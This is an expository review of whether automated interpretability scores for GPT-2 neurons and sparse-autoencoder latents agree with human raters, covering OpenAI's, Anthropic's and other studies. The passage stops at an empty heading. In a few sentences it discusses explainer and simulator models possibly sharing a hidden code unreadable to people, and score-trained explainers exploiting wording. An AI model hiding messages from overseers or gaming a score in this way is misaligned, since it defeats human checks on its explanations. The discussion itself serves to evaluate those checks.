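# Do automated interpretability scores agree with human judgments of neurons and latents?

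## What is compared when automated scores are checked against people

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe what the internal units of a neural network respond to. One model reads passages of text that activate a unit and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model tests the description and scores it. Researchers use these scores to find units whose descriptions they can trust, to tune their methods, and to compare ways of breaking a network into units. They score thousands or millions of units that nobody will ever look at individually. Several research groups have checked whether people reach the same verdicts, using samples small enough to go through by hand, and their findings depend a good deal on what they compared.

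### Neurons, latents and dictionaries

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation on the token. Many neurons respond to more than one kind of text, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

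A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units chosen from a large set. If x is the list of neuron activations on one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of neuron activations, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which unit i is active. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt list and also the total activation of the units, and the second penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero on any one token. Each unit is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and all the latents of one autoencoder together make up its dictionary.

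The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and their largest has 131,072. The latents themselves change with dictionary size. For example, a single latent for base64 strings (a way of writing data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 becomes three in the dictionary of 4,096. The team looked for an easily measured quantity that would show which dictionary is better, but found none that satisfied them and relied partly on reading latents by hand. Automated scores can take the place of that reading. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* uses one to support its claim that latents are more interpretable than the directions other methods find.

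### How a model writes and scores an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set up the procedure that later work has varied in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI released the resulting explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons the study covered in GPT-2 XL. Researchers first run a large body of text through the network and record how active the chosen unit is on every token. They then show a language model, the explainer, some of the passages that activate the unit, with the active tokens marked. For instance, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show it 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The explainer returns an explanation, usually a phrase or a sentence. Another model, the scorer, receives the explanation and fresh passages and predicts something about the unit's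 behaviour on them. The automated score measures how well the prediction matches the unit's recorded activity.

A low score therefore has at least three possible causes, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. The unit may have no simple meaning, the explainer may have missed its meaning, or the scorer may have failed to apply a good explanation.

In simulation, the original scoring task, the scorer goes by the name of simulator and predicts an activation for every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations aₜ and the simulated ones sₜ, over all tokens t:

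r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

The bars stand for averages. The result is 1 if the two series lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. It does not depend on the units, so a simulator is not penalized for predicting the right pattern on the wrong scale.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, and two simpler tasks have largely replaced it for sparse autoencoders. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each one. The score can simply be the share of correct answers, as in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent is active on the marked tokens.

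An invented latent for American football positions shows how the three tasks differ. The example uses three four-word sentences, with each word counted as one token. One explainer gives the narrow explanation "names of positions in American football", and another gives the broad explanation "text about American football".

| Sentence | True activations | Simulated, narrow explanation | Simulated, broad explanation |
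|---|---|---|---|
| The quarterback threw deep | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 2, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 6 |
| Their tight end scored | 0, 4, 8, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 6 |
| Meetings end at noon | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

For the narrow explanation, the numerator of the Pearson formula is 112 and the two sums in the denominator are about 110.7 and 128, which gives a simulation score of 0.94. With the broad explanation, the simulator spreads its predictions over "threw", "deep" and "scored", and the score drops to 0.55.

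On detection the two explanations tie. With either of them a competent scorer answers yes, yes and no, and gets all three sentences right.

Fuzzing again gives the two explanations different scores. In the 2024 method from EleutherAI, the research group behind the two newer tasks, the wrongly marked items also come from activating passages, so the sentence about meetings is not used. For example, two correct items could have "quarterback" and "tight end" marked, and two wrong ones "threw" and "scored". The narrow explanation lets the scorer sort all four. Under the broad one, the scorer accepts all four because every marked word belongs to text about football, and the fuzzing score is 0.50, no better than chance.

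An explanation can also score high on fuzzing and low on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a real latent whose explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A scorer shown "is needed" between marks can tell that it is such a verb. But linking verbs appear in all sorts of text, so the explanation is little help in finding the passages where this latent is active.

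Two terms from information retrieval describe these failures. Recall is the share of activating text that an explanation covers, and precision is the share of text fitting the explanation on which the latent is active. EleutherAI illustrates them with a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has low recall and high precision. Simulation penalizes overly broad explanations only lightly, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation. Detection also penalizes them lightly if the non-activating passages come from random text, which seldom contains "stop".

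### Three questions for a person

Studies with human raters most often ask them whether an explanation fits a set of examples. Paulo and colleagues use a four-step scale, from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The answer depends on which examples the raters see. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studies neurons in image models, points out that most human studies show only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Raters can then judge only recall on those inputs, so an explanation that is far too broad will look fine to them. An explanation can also be judged by how well it fits a latent's effect on the model's output. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rate input fit and output fit separately, and also rate the plausibility of the interpretation that joins them.

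A different question is whether the latent is interpretable at all, which can be assessed without an explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating examples from others, even if nobody can put that meaning into a sentence. They test this with intruder detection, in which a person or a model picks the one non-activating example out of five.

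The last question is which of two or more explanations is better. People often find comparing explanations easier than giving each an absolute rating, and they don't have to agree on what a "3" means, but the explanation they prefer may still be bad.

The football latent's fuzzing score of 0.50 matches human judgment on one of these questions but not on another. A person asked whether "text about American football" fits the marked words would probably say it is incomplete, which is consistent with the score. But the latent is plainly interpretable, so the score is misleading as a measure of the latent itself. It is low because the explainer gave an incomplete explanation, not because of a fault in the dictionary.

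The same people judging the same explanations can favor different ones depending on the question they are asked. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of prompting an explainer. Five of the researchers each judged one neuron from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, for 240 evaluations in total. They saw five explanations side by side without knowing which prompt had produced which, rated each from 1 to 5, and also picked the best. With GPT-4 as explainer, the Summary prompt got the highest average rating (4.40), but Highlight Summary was picked as best most often (21.7 percent of the time, against 20.4 for Summary). These gaps are well within sampling error, so the reversal itself is weak evidence, but when explanations are this close in quality, it matters which question a study uses.

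Paulo and Belrose treat people as the standard because, if interpretability means that a person can understand the latent, a model's verdict counts only so far as it matches a person's. An explanation could also, in principle, help the scorer through some code that people cannot read, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that Bills and colleagues checked human preferences partly to rule this out. The objection to using people as the standard is that their judgments are noisy and they see patterns that are not there. For image-model neurons, the supplement to the conference version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) puts the expected error in a human-derived correlation at 20 to 25 percent, even with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a model whose weights they had shuffled at random. Many of its latents still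 responded neatly to a single token such as "file", and others to scattered parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, so a pattern that a person can see may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. They also report latents that made no sense at first but did on closer inspection. The objection is strongest when the question is how well an explanation fits the latent's activations, because the recorded activations can show that a person is wrong. It is weaker when the question is whether people can interpret the latent, because a careful person's answer is then the thing under study, and the remedy is more people and more examples.

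### Measuring the agreement

The Pearson formula, which runs over tokens in a simulation score, runs over explanations or latents when automated scores are compared with human judgments. Each explanation or latent has one automated score and one human judgment. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of these values, so it measures only how well the two orders match. This suits human ratings because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. With no ties, Spearman correlation equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items.

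A high correlation can hide a complete failure on a neighbouring question. Suppose three latents have two explanations each, with these invented ratings and scores:

| Latent and explanation | Average human rating (1 to 4) | Automated score |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| A, second | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| B, first | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| B, second | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| C, first | 3.6 | 0.93 |
| C, second | 4.0 | 0.90 |

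Over the six rows, the Pearson correlation is 0.96 and the Spearman correlation is 0.83, which a paper could fairly report as strong agreement on fit. The correlation comes entirely from the large differences between latents. Within each of the three latents, the explanation that people rate lower gets the higher score, so anyone who used the score to choose between explanations of the same latent would choose wrongly every time.

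It therefore helps to separate three levels of agreement. Agreement on explanations requires the score to rank them as people do, which is hardest when two explanations describe the same latent. Agreement on latents requires the score to rank them by how interpretable people find them, which the invented score does perfectly. Agreement on dictionaries requires the average score over many latents to rank whole dictionaries as people do. A score that is poor on single latents may still rank dictionaries well, because averaging cancels random error, but averaging does not cancel bias. If a scorer underrates latents whose meaning depends on the wider context, and one dictionary has more of them, a larger sample will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

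Lee and colleagues' study of prompts ranks five groups of explanations by their averages, much as a comparison of dictionaries ranks dictionaries. When GPT-3.5 writes the explanations, the rankings by simulation score and by human rating differ only in the order of third and fourth place, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The correlation falls to 0.50 when GPT-4 writes them, but both correlations are over only five groups.

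A correlation over five items can establish little, as its Fisher interval shows. The interval is computed by converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is roughly normally distributed across samples with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Converting the values 1.96 standard errors on either side of z back to correlations gives an approximate 95 percent interval, which is slightly too narrow for Spearman correlations. Over five items, the interval for 0.90 runs from 0.09 to 0.99 and the interval for 0.50 from −0.68 to 0.96, so the two results are compatible. A correlation of 0.70 has an interval of 0.50 to 0.83 over 40 latents and 0.65 to 0.75 over 400. Here n is the number of independent units. Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings in 700 contexts, but these belonged to 81 explanations, so n is 81 for a correlation over explanations.

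Some papers report a match rate, the share of yes-or-no judgments on which model and person agree. This is not interchangeable with a correlation, because a match rate can be high even when the model cannot tell active passages from inactive ones. If a latent is inactive in 95 percent of the passages, a judge that always answers "inactive" will match a careful person 95 percent of the time. *C²R* (2026) reports both measures for a single user study, with a match rate of 97.3 percent between GPT-5-mini and people but a Pearson correlation of 0.74.

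Noise also puts a ceiling on agreement. Treat every measured value as a true value plus random error, and call the share of the variance that comes from the true values the reliability of the measurement. (The intraclass correlation is one way to estimate it.) If the errors of people and scorer are independent, the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true values multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The true values cannot correlate above 1, so

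observed correlation ≤ √(reliability of the human judgments × reliability of the automated score)

In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the scores of two people who did the test on the same 40 latents correlated at 0.87, which can stand in for the reliability of one person. If we assume a reliability of 0.95 for the automated scorer, the highest correlation we could expect between a person and the scorer is √(0.87 × 0.95), or 0.91. On a larger set of 56 latents, the correlation between a person and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.84. With a ceiling of 0.91, that implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the underlying values, which leaves less room for improvement than a ceiling of 1 would. The 0.87 is a rough figure, with a Fisher interval of 0.77 to 0.93, and it comes from only three to five prompts per latent. The person saw more prompts per latent in the larger set, so the ceiling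 there is probably somewhat higher.

The ceiling on the correlation is lower when people rate less carefully. If one person's reliability were 0.50, the ceiling with the same scorer would be 0.69, and an observed correlation of 0.65 would be close to the best that any scorer could do. Averaging three such people raises their joint reliability to 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.84. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If people and the scorer both see only the strongest activations and both rate the same overly broad explanation too highly, their shared error raises the observed correlation, and correcting for noise will not remove it.

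## GPT-4's scores for GPT-2 neurons and the labelers who checked them

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI published the paper by Bills and colleagues that introduced automated scoring and first compared the scores with human judgments. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller language model. These neurons are in the model's 48 MLP layers, which transform each token's representation separately and have 6,400 neurons each. Contractors judged some of the explanations for OpenAI, and two outside groups later tested the explanations and scores in other ways.

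### How GPT-4 predicts a neuron's activations

According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and gave the explainer the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations. Each excerpt is presented as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation on each token converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. Negative activations count as 0, and the largest activation ever observed for the neuron counts as 10. *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), a Chinese walkthrough of the paper, reproduces the list for a sentence about the sense of togetherness in a town. The activation is 3 on "together", 7 on "ness", 1 on "town" and 0 elsewhere, and the explanation is that the neuron finds phrases related to community.

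For each token t in a new excerpt, the simulator gives a probability pₜ(k) to every whole number k from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

sₜ = Σₖ k × pₜ(k)

If GPT-4 assigns a 60 percent probability to 8, 30 percent to 9 and 10 percent to 0, the predicted activation is 7.5. At first, each token's prediction required a separate run of the model. To speed this up, the researchers added example neurons to the prompt, with activations listed as "unknown" up to a random point and as real values after it. This let them collect the predictions for a whole excerpt at once.

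A neuron's real activations can cover any range, so the predictions need rescaling before they can replace the real values. If the predictions and real activations have correlation r, the best linear rescaling gives the predictions the same mean as the real activations and r times their standard deviation. The rescaled predictions then explain r² of the variance in the real activations, so a simulation score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent of the variance and a score of 0.15 to about 2 percent.

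Most neurons scored low. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, gives an average score of 0.15, and only 0.18 for explanations written by people. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but its researchers did not think most of them were very interesting. They also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had not understood. The slides include a neuron that GPT-4 explained as "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", with a score of 0.14. People who looked at the same neuron saw that it responds to text that follows a typing error, so the low score correctly reflects a poor explanation even though the neuron has a recognizable pattern.

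### Random passages and top passages

The same explanation can get very different scores on different passages. Bills and colleagues scored explanations on random excerpts and also on a mix of random excerpts and those with the highest activations, which they called top-and-random scoring. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the score in the released data comes from ten excerpts, five of each kind. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for the mix. A neuron is active so rarely that a random sample may contain hardly any of its activity. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so no short explanation could cover everything they respond to, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved.

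Top-and-random scores are higher, and a hypothetical neuron illustrates why. It responds to the word "stop", sometimes strongly, and weakly to some unrelated words. The explanation is "the word stop", and the simulator predicts 10 on every "stop" and 0 everywhere else.

| Kind of token | True activation | Simulated activation | Among 100 random tokens | Among 100 tokens from top passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
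| "stop", strong response | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| "stop", weak response | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated words | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0 | 89 | 85 |

The correlation is 0.29 on the random tokens alone and 0.82 on all 200 tokens, although the explanation and the neuron are the same and the explanation still misses ten of the eleven active tokens in ordinary text. The Pearson formula squares deviations from the mean, so five strong activations count for more than twenty weak ones. Consistent with this, OpenAI describes explanations that score at least 0.8 as covering, in GPT-4's judgment, most of what a neuron does when it is most active, and makes no such claim about its weaker activity.

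### What the labelers did

GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and read them as the simulator, so an explanation might help the simulator through a code people cannot read, which Atkinson and Feucht call steganography. Vague wording could cause a milder version of this problem. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30 percent of the explanations. One explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. A second copy of GPT-4 could well interpret the phrase in the sense the first copy used it, where a person would guess differently. The simulator is supposed to read an explanation as an ideal human reader would, and part of the contractors' job was to check that it did.

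For each neuron, the labelers saw five proposed explanations and the same excerpts given to the simulator, both top-activating and random, with the true activations marked in color. They rated how well each explanation captured the activation pattern and ranked the five. GPT-4 tended to give very similar explanations for the same neuron, so the researchers changed the examples in the prompt or asked for a numbered list of possible explanations.

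The labelers preferred the higher-scoring explanations. Neither Atkinson and Feucht nor the lecture slides give a percentage, so we can't tell from these accounts how strong the preference was or how it changed with the gap between two scores. The labelers could have preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 55 percent of pairs or in 95 percent, which would justify very different uses of the score. People would probably rank an explanation that scores 0.6 above one that scores 0.1 fairly reliably, but split on a pair that scores 0.32 and 0.30.

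The test was demanding in one respect, because all five explanations described the same neuron and the score could not match the labelers' judgments merely by separating easy neurons from hard ones. But the added variety among the explanations probably made the task easier than the usual one, in which a researcher chooses between explanations that GPT-4 produced from the same prompt and that differ by a few words.

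The labelers also had a different task from the simulator. They could see the true activations and judged whether an explanation fitted them, while the simulator had to predict activations from the explanation alone. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applies simulation to image models, but departs from OpenAI's version because people don't usually think about concepts by predicting exact activation values. A more direct test of whether explanations rely on wording that only GPT-4 can follow would give people only the explanation and compare their predictions with GPT-4's. Even so, the labelers' preference is decent evidence that the explanations they saw did not work mainly through such wording. This evidence would not cover an explainer trained to raise its simulation scores, because such training rewards any wording that helps the simulator, whether or not people can understand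 it.

Bills and colleagues also tried simulators of different sizes. Larger models simulated better, but Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators had still not reached human performance when measured by human evaluation. Some low scores may therefore come from the simulator, and a score depends on which simulator produced it. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator because OpenAI's interface did not give them GPT-4's token probabilities. They chose neurons whose published scores were above 0.35. With GPT-4 as explainer and OpenAI's original prompt, the average score for such neurons was 0.23. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, because the published explanations had gone through extra rounds of refinement and neurons selected for high scores tend to score lower the second time.

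### Replacing the neuron with its simulation

The second check on the simulation score involves no people. In ablation scoring, researchers run the network with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones and see how far its predictions of the next token move. They compare this with the damage from a much cruder replacement, in which the neuron stays fixed at its average activation μ. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

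ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the network's predicted probabilities on the text x, and m(x, n = s(x)) is its predictions when simulated activations replace those of neuron n. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the tokens of a text, and E averages over texts. The score is 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the predictions unchanged, 0 if it changes them as much as using the fixed average does, and negative if it changes them more. For example, if the average divergence is 0.010 with the fixed average and 0.004 with the simulation, the ablation score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6.

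On average, explanations with higher correlation scores also had higher ablation scores, and Bills and colleagues used correlation scoring for the rest of their work because it takes much less compute. But the two scores did not match closely. According to *大语言模型的解释*, explanations with a correlation score of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.3 on random excerpts and 0.6 on top-and-random ones.

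For small disturbances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the activation. If errors of the same size mattered equally on every token, a simulation with correlation r would have an ablation score of about r², or 0.81 for a correlation of 0.9. The reported ablation scores are much lower, which suggests that many of the remaining errors fall on tokens where the neuron matters more to the output, though the approximation may not hold for large disturbances.

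Atkinson and Feucht regard ablation as the gold standard of the two scores. On the question of human agreement, it shows only that an explanation can match the activations closely, and so presumably satisfy a labeler who is looking at them, while the simulated neuron is a poor replacement for the real one in the network. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit with the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences, and an explanation in terms of input text fits both.

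### An audit of the best-scoring neurons

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, around 0.6 percent of the total, whose explanations GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or higher, and drew 300 of them at random. Their first test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every string the explanation refers to and on no others. For example, a neuron explained as "years between 2000 and 2003" should be active on "2001" and inactive on "pizza".

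The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active. An inactive neuron counted as a Type I error, which lowers the explanation's precision. For the second, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the explanation. An active string that did not fit counted as a Type II error, which lowers recall. The researchers also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

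The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. Their F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations are therefore informative, but on average more than a third of the strings that fit an explanation did not activate its neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation.

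The errors are easy to understand once found. One neuron, explained as responding to "most" and words of comparison, was active in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist". Another, explained as responding to days of the week, was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and tended to be inactive on days of the week that did not follow "on". A third, explained as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to major changes. The researchers read 100 explanations with Type II errors and found opposites of this kind in at least six. More often, the neuron was active on an unrelated but coherent concept, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

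This test is probably stricter on recall than the explanations deserve, because any activation above zero counts, however weak, while the 0.8 scores were about the strongest activations. The same rule is lenient on precision, since even a faint response counts as a success, yet precision was only 0.64. Some of the Type I errors may reflect a change of text, however. GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences for the precision test, so they did not come from the text on which Bills and colleagues had computed their scores, and OpenAI had warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

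Across the 300 neurons, the F1 score correlated with GPT-4's score at −0.1, with a Fisher interval from −0.21 to 0.01. GPT-4's scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The result therefore can't show whether explanations that score 0.9 are better than those that score 0.2, though they may well be. But once a researcher has set a cutoff of 0.8, choosing the highest-scoring neurons brings no further gain in faithfulness by this measure.

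Huang and colleagues give an example of how a poor explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. The five top excerpts were chosen because they contain "2000". If a share q of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q for small q. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", that chance is about 0.5 percent, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score with a competent simulator.

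The contractors worked from the same excerpts as the simulator, which limits what their agreement with the score can establish. A labeler who wondered about "2001" would almost never have had an example to check, so the labeler and simulator could agree on the explanation because both made the same mistake. The labelers saw random excerpts as well as the top ones, but few random excerpts come close enough to an explanation to test its limits. OpenAI's released data include samples from several levels of activation, which would help people notice weak responses that an explanation leaves out. Type I errors require a different approach, because the examples that reveal them are ones on which the neuron is inactive. The surest way to find such examples is to start from the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did.

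In their second test, the researchers checked whether the neurons play the part in the network's behavior that the explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such swaps on groups of neurons with related explanations, about numbers, verbs, places, people's names, times and plurals. Together, these groups cover 27 percent of all explanations. For each task, the researchers used 256 pairs of sentences, ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score, and intervened on a growing share of them.

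On most tasks, neurons picked by GPT-4's explanations changed the answers no more often than randomly chosen neurons, though explanations about numbers did better than chance. Neurons that the researchers picked by directly measuring how closely their activations followed the relevant words did far better on every task, so the network contained neurons with the right effects, but the explanations did a poor job of identifying them. A swap on a single neuron never changed the answer in the predicted way on any task. These results don't contradict the labelers, who were asked to judge how well explanations fitted activations, not how neurons affected the network's output. For the same reason, people's endorsement of a score on those terms is limited evidence about a model's behavior.

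### Whether people and scores prefer the same prompts

Lee and colleagues used human ratings to choose the best way of presenting activations to the explainer. OpenAI's original prompt puts the activation value beside every token. Their Summary prompt shows the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, and Highlight puts brackets around those tokens in the text. A fourth prompt, Highlight Summary, does both, and a fifth adds the activation values. The researchers did the blind rating themselves because they thought the judgments were too difficult for crowdsourcing. They had a stake in the outcome, since they had devised four of the five prompts.

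With GPT-3.5 as explainer the prompts made a real difference, and people and scores largely agreed about it. Explanations from Summary had an average rating of 4.31 out of 5, against 3.49 for the original prompt, a gap about nine times its standard error. The raters chose Summary as best 32.5 percent of the time and the original prompt 14.2 percent. Simulation scores on random neurons put all five prompts in exactly the same order as the average ratings:

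| Prompt, with GPT-3.5 as explainer | Average human rating | Simulation score, random neurons | Simulation score, neurons above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4.31 | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| Highlight Summary | 4.20 | 0.124 | 0.283 |
| Highlight | 4.05 | 0.113 | 0.260 |
| Highlight Summary with values | 3.84 | 0.109 | 0.279 |
| Original | 3.49 | 0.096 | 0.242 |

The people rated neurons of the kind in the last column, where Highlight and the prompt with values change places.

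With GPT-4 as explainer, the agreement mostly disappears, but the prompts also differ little. Their average ratings range only from 4.27 to 4.40, with standard errors of about 0.05. On neurons with published scores above 0.35, the original prompt has the highest simulation score. Lee and colleagues point out that this comparison favors it, since those neurons were selected using explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the same prompt. On random neurons, the original prompt has no such lead. The five scores are within 0.005 of each other, about one standard error, and their Spearman correlation with the human ratings is −0.30. The differences in scores and ratings are too small for a disagreement between the two orderings to mean much.

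The ratings were also much more favorable than the scores. People rated GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt 4.37 out of 5 on average, while the simulation score for the same prompt on the same class of neurons averaged 0.23, or about 5 percent of the variance explained. The raters, who could see the activations, thought the explanations were good, although the score alone would suggest they were poor.

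## Dictionaries rated by both people and models at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Researchers who build sparse autoencoders often use automated scores to compare groups of units, such as latents with neurons or one dictionary with another. Between October 2023 and July 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published four papers in which people judged samples from such groups. In three of the papers, a language model also scored the groups. People and models agreed that latents are more interpretable than neurons. On closer comparisons, the papers either show people and models disagreeing or have too little human data to tell whether they agree.

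### Latents against neurons

In Bricken and colleagues' study, one of the researchers did all the human rating, without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning if a rater sees only their strongest activations, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The rater first formed an interpretation from the whole range and from the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. Each interval then got up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fit it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fit it and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. (One point was recoverable if the promoted tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects.)

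The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis.

For the automated score, Claude 2 read 49 examples for each unit and wrote an explanation. In a new conversation, it used the explanation to predict activations on 60 other examples of nine tokens each. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true activations over these 540 tokens. Thirty of the examples came from across the activation range, ten were random, and twenty showed the unit's top tokens in other contexts, to test whether the explanation included the context a token needs as well as the token itself. In a second test, Claude used the same explanation to pick out the tokens that the unit promotes from a list in which half the tokens were random.

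Latents scored higher than neurons on both automated tests, as they had with the human rater. The margins are harder to compare because a correlation and a 14-point rubric have no common scale, but the test on promoted tokens allows a rough comparison. Median accuracy on that test was 74 percent for latents and 53 percent for neurons, where guessing gives 50 percent. Latents were therefore about half of the way from chance to a perfect score, and neurons about 6 percent of the way. On the human rubric, latents received 86 percent of the maximum score and neurons received zero. Neurons were at or near the bottom on both measures, but latents did much better with the human rater than with Claude.

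Both comparisons left out 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were never active in the sample, and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Bricken and colleagues say that almost none of the latents in this rarely active group are interpretable, so including them would have narrowed the gap for people and probably for Claude too.

The automated gap also depends on which examples the scorer sees. Active tokens were far more common in the 60 examples than in ordinary text, so the team tried weighting each example by how often its kind occurs. With these weights, many latents scored close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. Latents are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so even a few false alarms outweigh the true activations.

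Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and the scorer finds every active token but also wrongly marks 1 percent of the inactive ones. If activations are either on or off, the correlation is 0.10. For a neuron that is active on 46 percent of tokens, the average for neurons on the random examples, the same error rate gives 0.99. The corrected score is therefore lower for latents that are rarely active, and Bricken and colleagues had good reason not to use it as their main result. But the size of the gap Claude measured between latents and neurons depends partly on how the team chose the examples.

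Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using the stronger Claude 3 Opus to write and score the explanations. The activations of 100 random latents were significantly easier to predict from explanations than those of 100 random neurons. The researchers also inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves and found the neurons significantly less interpretable, with most of them active in several unrelated contexts. People and Opus therefore agree that the latents are more interpretable, but the researchers report no human ratings for these units, so the sizes of the human and automated differences can't be compared.

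Opus also graded how well explanations fit the text on which a latent is active. A 0 means the explanation is irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 1 means it is only vaguely related or fits text far from the active token. A 2 means it is loosely related to the active token or fits the text around it, and a 3 means it fits the active text cleanly. The researchers applied this rubric to about 1,000 activations for each of four latents chosen for their straightforward meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Opus gave high grades to the strongest activations and lower grades to weaker ones. Randomly chosen latents again scored better than randomly chosen neurons.

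Templeton and colleagues describe only one check of these grades by people. They say in a footnote that they looked at "a number of examples to ensure they were generally handled correctly", but they don't report how many examples or how often they agreed with Opus. They may well have caught gross failures this way, but we can't determine from this check how often a person would have given a 2 where Opus gave a 3.

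The rubric also covers only text that activates the latent, so, like human ratings of top activations, it can miss explanations that are too broad. Templeton and colleagues say it was harder to measure how reliably a latent responds to text that fits its explanation, partly because such text is difficult to generate without bias.

### A dictionary that Claude and the human rater ranked differently

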